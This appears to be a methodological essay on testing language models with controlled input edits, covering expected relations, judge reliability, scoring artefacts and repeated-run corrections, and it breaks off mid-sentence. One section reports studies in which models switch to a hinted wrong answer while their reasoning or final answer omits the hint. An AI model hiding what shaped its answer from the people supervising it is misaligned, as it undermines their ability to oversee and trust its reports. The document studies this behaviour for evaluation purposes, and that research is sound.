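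In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) expect a model's advice on natural hazards to differ when the hazard or the place in the question changes, so they treat lower similarity between the answers as better. Their 1,412 questions include, for example, how an electricity grid should prepare for a given hazard in a given place. Gemini 2.5's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, which the researchers attribute to Gemini's more generic advice.

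That explanation is plausible, but the similarity score can't distinguish a good new answer from a bad one. If a question about wildfire became a question about drought and the model replied with advice on ice storms, the score would be excellent. A separate measure in *SCORE*, which checks details such as the hazard and the place against source documents, might catch this error. The similarity score could also penalize a good answer, because some advice, such as installing backup power, may be right for both a hurricane and an ice storm.

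Expecting "any difference" can even require a wrong answer. Cho and colleagues added a negation and expected the output to differ. Suppose a model reads that a man is playing a guitar and has to judge the statement "The man is performing for an audience." The correct label is "neutral", because he may be playing at home. "The man is not performing for an audience" is just as unsupported, so the label should stay "neutral". The catalogue also contains a more exact relation, in which negating the statement reverses the label. This works for "entailment" and "contradiction", but the declaration has to add that "neutral" does not change.

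### When the new answer can be specified

Sometimes the new answer follows from the model's own earlier outputs. If a model lists the people and places named in text $a$ and in text $b$, its list for the two texts joined together should be the union of the two lists:

$$f(a+b)=f(a)\cup f(b)$$

As in the shortest-route test, the evaluator needs no correct list to detect an error.

The relation with the 80% violation rate in Cho and colleagues' tests is also of this type. It swaps two entities in an asymmetrical relationship, such as parent and child, and requires the output to give the opposite relationship. Cho and colleagues list it among their most effective relations, but requiring a specific answer is fair only if no other answer is right, and pairs like Charles I and Charles II have more than one right answer.

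Experts can also supply the new answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the people who build a test set edit its items by hand in small ways that usually change the correct label. The resulting group of near-identical items, with their labels, is called a contrast set. In one example, the original sentence truthfully describes two chow dogs face to face in a picture. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false.

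They proposed this because ordinary test sets have gaps that let simple rules succeed. In one well-known set of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples of entailment, so a model can score well by noticing the words. Gardner and colleagues therefore give credit only when the model labels the whole set $C(x)$ correctly:

$$\text{consistent}(x)=\mathbf{1}\big(f(x')=y'\text{ for every }(x',y')\in C(x)\big)$$

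The set should include the original item, because otherwise a model that always answers "false" would pass the example with the dogs. Across ten datasets, the models of the time did up to 25% worse on contrast sets than on the original test items. Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can expose a fault but can't rule one out, since nobody can label every possible edit. They advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing the edits, because that would tailor the set to that model's quirks.

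Computer programs allow a cheaper method, because a correct solution can produce the required outputs. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Success is in the Details*, took easy programming problems and made small changes to the wording that altered the task, such as "add one" to "double". Experienced competition programmers checked that each new problem was solvable and wrote a solution $S'$ for it. The researchers then ran this solution on the original test inputs:

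$$\text{output}'_i=S'(\text{input}_i)$$

The test inputs stay the same, so a drop in performance can't come from harder inputs. Most of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did markedly worse on the 186 edited problems, often by more than 15%. Their most common error was solving the original problem instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, did slightly better on the edited versions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, worked in the other direction. They changed one piece of logic in a correct program and had a new task description written from the changed program. Four programmers who had not seen any model outputs then checked that the description matched the program. Either way, someone has to confirm the match, because running a program gives the right outputs only for the task it performs.

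### When the right response is a question

If an edit deletes the purchase date from a refund request, the model should ask for the date, because a confident *grant* or *deny* would be a guess.

*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) makes this expectation explicit for programming assistants. It distinguishes task descriptions that are ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, where inconsistent means that the requirements contradict each other. In all three cases, the model should ask a question and write correct code once it has the answer. The expected relation therefore covers two turns, and the evaluator has to supply correct answers to the model's questions.

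*When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) also uses incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions, but scores the share of problems for which the model's first program passes the tests. Under that score, a sensible question would count as a failure. It can be reasonable to expect either a guess or a question. A tool that suggests code as a programmer types may do well to guess, while a system about to delete customer records should ask. The evaluator has to choose which response to expect and make sure the model is allowed to give it. The instructions in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), for example, tell the model either to write code or to ask one question.

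A model that always asks a clarifying question would pass every test of this kind. The evaluator therefore also needs to include complete requests, for which asking such a question counts as a violation.

### *Small Edits, Big Consequences*

The cost of leaving such choices open is visible in a study of whether models ignore harmless edits and respond to important ones. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and edited each one up to ten times in a row. They used three families of edit:

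- Progressive deletion removes 10% of the text at each step.
- A lexical flip swaps one important word, for example "max" for "min".
- Jargon inflation replaces an ordinary word with an obscure technical one.

Ismailov and Asanova ran each family twice, once with the original function name and once with the name replaced by the neutral word "solved". Six models produced 11,853 programs, which they ran against the tests for the unedited problems. The approximate pass rates were as follows.

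| Edit | Function name kept | Function name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon inflation | 56% | 46% |
| Lexical flip | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova's headline figures come from the runs that kept the name. Models still passed in 85% of cases after deletion and in 56% after jargon inflation. After a lexical flip, only 54% of programs "reacted", meaning that they failed the original tests. To save money, Ismailov and Asanova ran the three reasoning models only on flips and jargon with the name replaced, so the headline figures cover only three of the six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

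Ismailov and Asanova interpret the 85% pass rate in incompatible ways. They introduce deletion as "harmless noise" that a model should ignore or ask about, and in their results section they call the pass rate "genuine robustness". But in their abstract they present it as a fault, under the words "Robust to noise when they should fail". The amount of deletion is also unclear. They say the prompt loses 90% of its text, but their method section describes removing 10% of the *remaining* text ten times, which leaves $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

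Declaring the expected response beforehand would have fixed the point at which it changes. People unfamiliar with a problem could read each shortened version, together with the function name, and judge whether it still describes a single task. If it does, the program should pass the original tests; otherwise, the model should ask a question. Ismailov and Asanova required code in their instructions, which they acknowledge suppressed questions and refusals. The 85% probably includes both correct reconstructions from clues such as the function name and guesses that happened to match a well-known problem, which the pass rate can't distinguish.

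The 54% figure has a different weakness. A program that fails the old tests doesn't do the old task, but it may not do the new one either. Between 8% and 15% of the unedited problems also went unsolved, so some failures would have occurred without any flip. Adding tests for the edited problem would sort the programs into four groups, according to whether they pass or fail each set of tests.

| | Passes the new tests | Fails the new tests |
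|---|---|---|
| Passes the old tests | The tests don't distinguish the two tasks | The model solved the old task |
| Fails the old tests | The model adapted | The program is wrong for both tasks |

Ismailov and Asanova measured only the totals of the two rows. They recognise this limit and suggest new tests for every edit, which Luo and colleagues showed is feasible. Another useful precaution is to count a failure on the edited task only if the model had solved the original, as Zhang and colleagues do in one of their measures.

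The top row matters most for jargon. In the main example, the original problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The edits replace "characters" with "glyphs", "graphemes" and finally "morphemes". All the models kept splitting the text at spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova count as a failure to adapt. But a run of non-space glyphs also ends at a space, so the old program still gives the right count. With "morphemes", the definition hardly makes sense, and a clarifying question might be the best response.

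Claude Sonnet 4 generated both the flip and the jargon edits from prompts to change exactly one word so that the new problem "will not pass the same test cases". For jargon, this contradicts the stated design, in which the importance of the edit is ambiguous. The flip prompt does not mention quantifiers or opposites. Unless each edited problem is checked, the correct response is not known for either family.

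Replacing the function name lowered the pass rate by 10 to 21 percentage points in every family, which shows without any such check that the models relied on the name to work out the task. Whether that reliance is a fault again depends on what the rest of the prompt still specified.

### Expectations that apply only if the answer changes

An expected relation can cover a model's explanation as well as its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people who supervise them want to know whether that reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding prompt features that pointed to a particular answer. In a 2025 study separate from the one on judges, Chen and colleagues extended the method to six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. If the hint changes the answer, the reasoning is expected to mention the hint.

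Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with 498 questions. Each model first answered without a hint ($a_{\text{base}}$) and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer ($a_{\text{target}}$), for example a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C. The expected relation is

$$a_{\text{hint}}\neq a_{\text{base}}\ \text{ and }\ a_{\text{hint}}=a_{\text{target}}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the reasoning acknowledges the hint}$$

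The condition held in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% or 82.6% of them, depending on how acknowledgment was judged. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had found 39%. Young suggests that the gap is due to his more explicit hints, a different standard for acknowledgment and updates to the model.

A conditional expectation doesn't cover cases where its condition fails. A model that switches to a wrong answer because of a hint still satisfies the relation if its output acknowledges the hint's influence. The evaluator should therefore also report how often hints changed the answer, which in Young's test ranged from 20.2% of hinted runs for one model to 44.6% for another. A separate invariance expectation could require that a false hint not change the answer.

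The declaration must also specify where the acknowledgment should appear. Young's rough keyword search found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who sees only the answer would therefore usually miss an acknowledgment that a supervisor reading the reasoning would find.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the expectation itself. They argue that any explanation leaves things out, so omitting a hint may make the reasoning incomplete without making it false. When they substituted three dots for reasoning that omitted the hint, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

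They also sampled the reasoning many times and measured how often at least one of several samples mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 samples, this figure approached 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. The figure can be high even when a person reading a single sample would usually see no mention of the hint. If each sample independently had a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time.

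The dispute is easier to resolve once the evaluator states the purpose of the expectation. If it is meant to warn a supervisor who reads one reasoning text, an omission violates it regardless of the cause. If it is meant to establish whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, an omission is only one piece of evidence, and Zaman and Srivastava are right to ask for more.

### Edits whose proper effect is disputed

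For some edits, informed people disagree about how the output should respond. Suppose a model suggests diagnoses from a short case description, and an evaluator changes the patient from a man to a woman. The list should change if the patient has sudden abdominal pain, because complications of pregnancy become possible, but not if the patient has a cut finger. With chest pain, doctors may agree that sex is relevant but disagree about how far it should move a heart attack up or down the list. The catalogue is little help here because Cho and colleagues left out papers that test only for fairness or bias.

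The evaluator can ask experts to label each version of a case without seeing the other version or the model's outputs. The labels then determine the expected relation, which can be invariance for the cut finger and a specific change for the abdominal pain. This works best where the experts agree. Luo and colleagues settled disagreements between two programmers by adding a third and taking the majority. That is reasonable for deciding whether a programming problem is solvable, but a two-to-one vote on a diagnosis may hide a real division in medical opinion. Experts can also share a bias. If the doctors who label the cases overlook heart disease in women, a model that does the same will be scored as correct.

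Agreement on one kind of label is weak evidence of agreement on another. In Shomee and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether an answer gave specific, supported details of the hazard, but only 52% of the time on the same question about its timeline. The evaluator should measure agreement on the exact judgment the test relies on.

Where experts differ within limits, the declaration can accept a range of responses. If $p$ is the probability the model assigns to a heart attack, the expectation could be

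$$L\le p(x')-p(x)\le U$$

with the limits $L$ and $U$ set to include every change that a substantial share of the experts would defend. The catalogue has a simple relation of this type. When an edit replaces a named entity with a more general one, the model may give either the same relation or a more general one. A range avoids false alarms at the price of missing some faults, and if the limits are wide enough, hardly any output can violate them.

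If the evaluator can't specify even a range, they can report the change without calling it a fault. For example, they might report that changing the patient from a man to a woman moved heart attack out of first place in 12 of 100 cases and into first place in 3. Readers with a firm view of the medicine can then draw their own conclusion, especially if the evaluator publishes the cases. This approach would have suited Ismailov and Asanova's jargon edits, whose importance they considered ambiguous from the start. The evaluator has to choose this approach before seeing any results, because otherwise they could count the same 12 changes as a fault in one model and as a neutral observation in another.

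## How should the outputs be judged?

How a judge turns replies into verdicts can create or hide flips. For the refund model, the evaluator could fix the judging rules before the run as follows.

| Field | Declaration for the refund decision |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Read the last line that begins with "Decision:" and ignore the rest of the reply |
| Equivalence | "Approved" and "refund granted" count as *grant*; an offer of store credit counts as *deny* |
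| Tolerance | None, because the verdict has only two values |
| Invalid replies | Count refusals, replies without a decision and failed requests separately, and report them beside the flip rate |
| Judge | A named version of the extraction program or, if a model reads the replies, its version, prompt and settings |
| Blinding | The judge gets one reply at a time, in random order, with no label showing which request was edited |

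### Extracting the answer

A reply usually contains more than its answer. *SEPAL* (2026), a study of how to combine the answers of several models, uses the same program to extract answers for every method it compares. The program deletes any separate reasoning, looks for an explicit final-answer marker near the end, and tries weaker patterns if it finds none. If nothing matches, it returns an invalid result. During development, the researchers found that their rule for yes/no questions was too narrow for replies such as "A: Yes". They corrected the rule for all the methods and rescored the affected stored replies without running any model again. An evaluator who saves the raw replies and records the program's version with each score can do the same.

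A fixed text pattern can misjudge a large share of replies. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, on 15 tasks. They judged the replies with a pattern-matching program and with a large language model, whose verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample. Sometimes the program found no answer, which lowered Llama-3 70B's accuracy on open-ended mathematics by 29 percentage points. In other cases it found a correct answer but marked it wrong. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on questions about a passage, yet its accuracy fell by 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such drops largely to wordy answers.

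Both failures affect sensitivity scores, because an edit can change how a model words its reply. If the hardship story leads the refund model to open with sympathy and leave out its decision line, the program may record a change even though the customer still gets the refund.

A language model handles varied wording better, but its extractions need checking too. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, a first check flagged 5 of 100 extractions as possibly unfaithful. A person then reviewed those five and ten others, and confirmed one clear error and one ambiguous case. The reported accuracy of 98–99% is therefore right only if the first check missed nothing in the remaining 85.

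A model judge that explains its verdict can give reasons that conflict with it. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Judge Reliability Harness* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning was often inconsistent with the score it returned for transcripts of AI agents, and they used Claude Opus 4.5 for that task instead. An evaluator who keeps such a judge has to state whether the reasoning or the score counts.

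### Replies with no usable answer

Studies differ on whether to count unusable replies as errors. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, distinguishes wrong answers, replies with no readable answer, and requests that crashed or timed out, but counts all of them as incorrect. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable replies out of its accuracy figures. In a hand-checked sample of 500 replies, extraction failed on 1.3%, because the model contradicted itself, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. The paper justifies the exclusion by arguing that the model, not the extraction program, is at fault. That seems to be a reason to count these replies as errors, since excluding them removes the model's own faults from its score.

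In a sensitivity test, the way the evaluator handles unreadable replies can matter more than the edit. Suppose the refund model grants all 100 source requests. After Edit A, it grants 84, denies 6 and gives no readable decision on 10. The flip rate is 6 of 90 (6.7%) if the evaluator drops the unreadable pairs and 16% if an unreadable reply counts as a change. A program that records *deny* whenever it finds no decision also reports 16%, but it wrongly counts the 10 unreadable replies as denials. This fallback can also hide changes, because it records *deny* for both replies in a pair when neither is readable, and so counts them as agreeing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats extraction failures and fallback behaviour as part of a judge's reliability.

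Refusals need their own category, separate from malformed replies, because a refusal may be a response to the text's content, whereas a malformed reply more often points to a problem with the output format. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as judges and recorded the two separately. When a Claude Sonnet model had to choose the more relevant of two passages, it refused in 24.7% of cases and gave malformed replies in another 22.4%.

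### Equivalence and tolerance

Numerical scores, unlike labels, need a tolerance that sets how far two outputs can differ and still count as matching. Bellibatlu and colleagues had judges rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 under two instructions that differed only in wording. Rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points more than repeating it unchanged did. When they merged the ratings into *high* (4 or 5) and *low* (1 to 3), this difference shrank to 7.4 points. Both calculations used the same ratings, so about three-fifths of the original effect came from the number of categories. A different cutoff would have given a different figure, and any cutoff counts some small moves as changes while ignoring larger ones. This one counts a move from 3 to 4 but not a move from 1 to 3.

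Dev and colleagues also found that judges were less stable on a longer scale. On a scale of 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 4 of 10 paraphrased student essays. But its average error on the essay benchmark was 0.34 points, so allowing a difference of one point would probably have removed many of its failures.

The right tolerance depends on how people will use the score. If a school passes essays that score 4 or more, a move from 3 to 4 changes a pupil's result, while a move from 5 to 6 does not. The evaluator should choose the tolerance before the run.

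The evaluator also has to decide whether the judge compares the two answers with each other or each answer with a reference. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong hides a change from one wrong option to another. But the two answers can also share an error, which the judge can't detect by comparing them only with each other. In about 27% of all cases tested by Cho and colleagues, the outputs satisfied the expected relation but the answer to the source input was wrong.

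### When the scoring method creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research came from the scoring. They tested seven models, including Google's Gemma-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, on three multiple-choice benchmarks and three that required free-text answers. For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, which varied features such as instruction wording, option labels and the requested answer format. All the models used greedy decoding.

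They scored the models in two ways. The first used answer-likelihood scoring, the conventional method for multiple-choice questions, which selects the option the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. For two of the free-text benchmarks, it instead used rules that extract the answer and compare it with a reference. The second used a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the original question, the reference answer and the model's written reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

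On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under answer-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also state that the judge-scored accuracies varied by 0.17, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. The standard deviation of 12 values with range $R$ is at least $R/\sqrt{24}$, or 0.035 for a range of 0.17. Their detailed results list standard deviations of 0.0046 and, with a second judge, 0.0048, so the stated range is probably an error.

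They also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. The table gives the average correlation between two templates' rankings, where 1 means the same order. Both methods cover the same models within each row. The last column comes from human labels of one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
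|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

The improvement in stability is large, but some of it may come from letting the model write its answer rather than from better judging. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the switch also changed the model's output from probabilities over the options to a written reply. A rule can also be as stable as a model judge, as it was on MATH, where a program simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equivalent.

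The choice of model judge can matter too. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found nearly the same results for most models. But the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

The human labels are harder to reconcile with Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact. Three students judged 600 answers per benchmark, and correctness was the same under all 12 templates on 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues count this as evidence for their conclusion, but the same figures mean that at least one template changed whether the answer was right on 27% of questions overall and 48% of those in GPQA.

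An average score can stay the same even when correctness on individual questions changes. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 80 out of 100 correctly with one template, and questions 21 to 100 correctly with another. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but correctness differs on 40 questions.

Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict test, since a single different answer fails it. The kappa values that Hua and colleagues report allow a fairer estimate for two templates. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, the average share of questions on which two templates differ in correctness is

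$$(1-\kappa)\cdot 2p(1-p)\le\frac{1-\kappa}{2}$$

The overall value of 0.81 means that two templates differ on at most about 9% of questions, and the GPQA value of 0.67 means they differ on at most about 16%, not counting changes from one wrong answer to another. Conventional scoring therefore exaggerated the swings in accuracy, but the answers to a noticeable minority of questions still depended on the template.

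### How judge errors become flips

Suppose two replies are equally correct, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on each with probability $e$, independently. Its two verdicts differ when it errs on exactly one reply, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. A judge that is right 95% of the time would therefore produce a flip rate of $2\times0.05\times0.95=0.095$, or 9.5%, for a model whose correctness never changed.

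If correctness really differs in a share $d$ of the pairs, the expected flip rate is

$$d+2e(1-e)(1-2d)$$

With the same judge, a true rate of 10% would appear as 17.6%, and a true rate of 100% as 90.5%. Judge errors therefore make a model look worse both when it correctly stays the same and when it correctly changes.

A judge's accuracy on one task does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen-3 14B judged 99.1% of answers correctly on ARC-Challenge but only 80.9% on CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every reply, they would produce spurious flips in about 2% of pairs on ARC-Challenge and 31% on CoQA.

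A judge's errors on similar replies are often correlated. A judge that mistakes store credit for a refund will probably do so in both replies of a pair, which creates no flip. Errors are more harmful if they depend on the edit. For example, if the judge misreads long replies more often and the hardship story makes replies longer, the judge will report an effect on decisions even though the decisions did not change.

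Hand-labelled replies allow a correction. Let $a$ be the share of true grants that the judge labels *grant*, $b$ the share of true denials that it wrongly labels *grant*, and $m$ the share of all replies that it labels *grant*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the true share of grants as

$$\frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

If the judge labels 95% of grants correctly, mislabels 10% of denials as grants and labels 78% of all replies *grant*, the estimated share of replies that are actually grants is $(0.78-0.10)/(0.95-0.10)=80\%$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by adding the correctly labelled grants to the mislabelled denials to get the total number of *grant* labels.

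The correction applies to shares of replies and cannot identify which pairs flipped. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions of the requests, the measured difference between their grant rates is the true difference multiplied by $a-b$, here 0.85. Judge errors therefore shrink a difference between averages, even though they inflate a low flip rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero. It also notes that using one set of hand labels for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on each. The judge's error rate may also differ between replies to the source inputs and replies to the perturbed ones, so the labelled sample should include both.

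### The judge's version, prompt and view of the replies

A model judge's verdicts depend on its prompt as well as its version. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning on 10 questions, with 20 trials each, and found that the majority verdict changed on several of them. It therefore defines the judge as the combination of model and prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats a judge as the same measuring instrument when its prompt gains a typo or a line break, but as a new instrument that needs its own test when the prompt is restructured.

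Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this dependence on a larger scale, partly in response to Hua and colleagues. They argue that if a model judge makes other models look stable, someone should measure the judge's own stability. Each of their 880 items appeared under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" After they subtracted the disagreement between identical prompts, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on such factual questions and by 3.4 points when the judges had to choose the more relevant passage. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, so differences in meaning could explain some of the drop.

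In an earlier version of their benchmark, for example, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge with a consistent opinion appeared to contradict itself. This inflated disagreement for every judge and was one reason the team withdrew that version.

The declaration should also state how the evaluator runs the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating to 99.8% of repeated prompts when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly. The figure was 68.4% when the prompts went through an agent program that sent items in batches and did not expose the temperature setting.

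A judge that knows which reply came from the edited input may look for the effect it expects. Chen and colleagues asked people whether an edit changed the strength of a scientific claim without telling them which text was edited. Hua and colleagues included the original question in the judge's prompt instead of the template that produced the reply.

A judge that can't see which version of the request a reply came from may still need facts from that request. Classifying refund replies as *grant* or *deny* requires only the reply, but judging whether the decision is correct also requires the purchase date in that version of the request. Hiding the version will sometimes fail, since a reply that mentions a sick child reveals that the request contained the story. If the judge compares two replies, the evaluator should show them in both orders. In the withdrawn version of Bellibatlu and colleagues'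 benchmark, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect.

### Auditing a model judge

An evaluator can test a model judge with the same kind of declared edits as any other model. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, present software for doing this. They write a judge's verdict $z$ as

$$z=\kappa\big(M(P,R,x,y)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the judge model with its settings, $P$ is its prompt and $R$ is the rubric of scoring criteria. The judge reads an input $x$ and the output $y$ it must grade, and the program $\kappa$ extracts a verdict from the judge's reply. An auditor can edit $P$, $R$, $x$ or $y$, while $M$, $\kappa$ and the set of possible verdicts stay fixed.

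Each edit's declaration specifies its target, the items it applies to, how to generate and validate it, and the expected relation. For example, one edit adds to the input a requirement that the existing output does not meet. A language model writes the requirement, and a separate model checks it. The output's score should then fall, so the edit applies only to outputs scored above the minimum. Hassell and colleagues do not use such directional edits when a judge chooses the better of two outputs, because an output can lose some quality and still be the better one.

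The experiments tested three judges on three datasets, using edits generated by two language models. The judges scored conversations from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench, chose between two answers based on web searches in Search Arena, and marked solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong in GSM8K. Each dataset used the same types of edit for all six combinations of judge and generator.

No judge was best on every measure. On MT-Bench, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after only 2.4–2.8% of harmless edits, compared with 11.7–12.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it also detected fewer of the added flaws (47–53% compared with 65–69%). On GSM8K, Gemma's verdicts on the original solutions were about 90% accurate, yet it detected only 9–10% of the added flaws. A judge can also give consistent verdicts on repeated runs and still be sensitive to irrelevant edits. On Search Arena, Gemma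 changed its verdict in at most 0.4% of repeats but after 13.8–16.0% of harmless edits.

The model that generated the edits mattered more for directional tests. Switching generators changed the flip rate under harmless edits by 0.5 percentage points on average and the detection rate for added flaws by 7.5 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GSM8K, detection rose from 48.6% to 67.6%. Part of the difference arises because the flip rates were low to begin with, but the detection rates still changed about twice as much relative to their averages. A plausible reason is that one generator writes a glaring error where another writes a subtle one. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the declaration specifies how serious the flaw should be.

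In a worked example, Hassell and colleagues audited DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 250 MT-Bench items with nine types of harmless edit and five types of directional edit. Reordering the rubric's criteria without changing their content gave a flip rate of 15.9%, compared with 4.0% for repeated runs of the unedited items. For one item, the average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. A harmless edit counted as a violation only if the score moved by more than one point, whereas any decrease after a directional edit counted as detecting a flaw. A one-point drop would therefore pass both tests, and some detections could be random dips in the score.

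The software's planning model excluded changes in length from the harmless edits for this example. The rubric gave higher scores for depth, and a longer response may have more depth, so a higher score could be correct. If the rubric scored only for factual accuracy, a change in length could be a fair test of invariance.

Added words can change what a text claims, even when a rubric does not mention length. Chen and colleagues tried to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning, but their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after they filtered out such phrases, annotators disagreed about whether naming something more precisely makes a claim stronger. Agreement on both kinds of lengthening fell below the preset minimum of 75%, so they excluded these edits from the test.

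## How do repeated trials separate an effect from random variation?

An evaluator who runs the original and edited prompts only once each can't tell whether a difference in the responses comes from the edit or from the model's random variation. Running each prompt repeatedly makes it possible to separate the two, but Zheng and colleagues note that studies applying metamorphic testing to language models often rely on single runs or a few samples.

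### Flips without an edit

Suppose the refund model correctly grants a valid request with probability $p$ each time it runs, and the runs are independent. By the same calculation as for judge errors, two runs of the identical request disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% at $p=0.9$. If the evaluator tested 100 such requests with an edit that had no effect, about 18 decisions would still flip. The repeat flip rate is the share of items whose output differs between two runs of the same unedited input. Its expected value is highest at $p=0.5$, where half of all pairs disagree, and falls to zero when the model always gives the same answer.

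### Correcting the flip rate

Let $q$ be the probability of a correct decision after the edit. One run of the source input and one run of the perturbed input disagree with probability

$$D_{\text{between}}=p(1-q)+q(1-p)=p+q-2pq$$

Two runs of the source input disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the perturbed input with probability $2q(1-q)$. The mean of these two is

$$D_{\text{within}}=p(1-p)+q(1-q)=p+q-p^2-q^2$$

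Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves only the effect of the edit:

$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=p^2+q^2-2pq=(p-q)^2$$

Suppose adding a hardship story lowers the probability of a correct grant from 0.9 to 0.7. One run of each version will disagree with probability $0.9\times0.3+0.7\times0.1=0.34$. Two runs of the same version will disagree with probability 0.18 for the original and 0.42 for the edited version, which average 0.30. The difference between 0.34 and 0.30 is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 drop in probability. Most of the 34% raw flip rate therefore comes from random variation, even though the edit has a substantial effect.

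The correction needs repeated runs of both versions. Subtracting only the source input's repeat flip rate gives $0.34-0.18=0.16$, four times the correct value. If the edit had instead raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the same shortcut would give −0.08. When $p=0.5$, the versions disagree 50% of the time whatever the value of $q$, so the shortcut gives 0 even for an edit that makes the model grant every request. The full correction for that edit gives $0.50-0.25=0.25$, or $0.5^2$.

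Squaring removes the direction of a shift and makes small effects look tiny, since a shift of 10 percentage points becomes 0.01. The evaluator should therefore also report the average of $p-q$, although opposite shifts cancel out in that average. If an edit raises the probability by 0.2 on half the items and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest, the average of $p-q$ is zero, while the average of $(p-q)^2$ is 0.04.

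### How many runs are enough?

With $k$ runs of each version, the evaluator can compare every pair of runs within and between the versions. Suppose the model grants the source request in 9 of 10 runs and the perturbed request in 7 of 10. Of the 100 pairs with one run from each version, 34 disagree. Of the 45 pairs within each version, 9 disagree for the source input and 21 for the perturbed input, or 20% and 46.7%. The estimate is $0.340-0.333=0.007$. If $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are the observed shares of correct decisions, the same calculation in one step is

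$$(\hat p-\hat q)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\hat q(1-\hat q)}{k-1}$$

The result is far below 0.04, the squared difference between the observed shares of 0.9 and 0.7. With ten runs, a gap this large often occurs by chance, and the second term subtracts the amount that chance adds on average. Some estimates will be negative. The evaluator should keep them when averaging over items, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

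The precision of a single item's result improves slowly. The standard error of $\hat p-\hat q$ is

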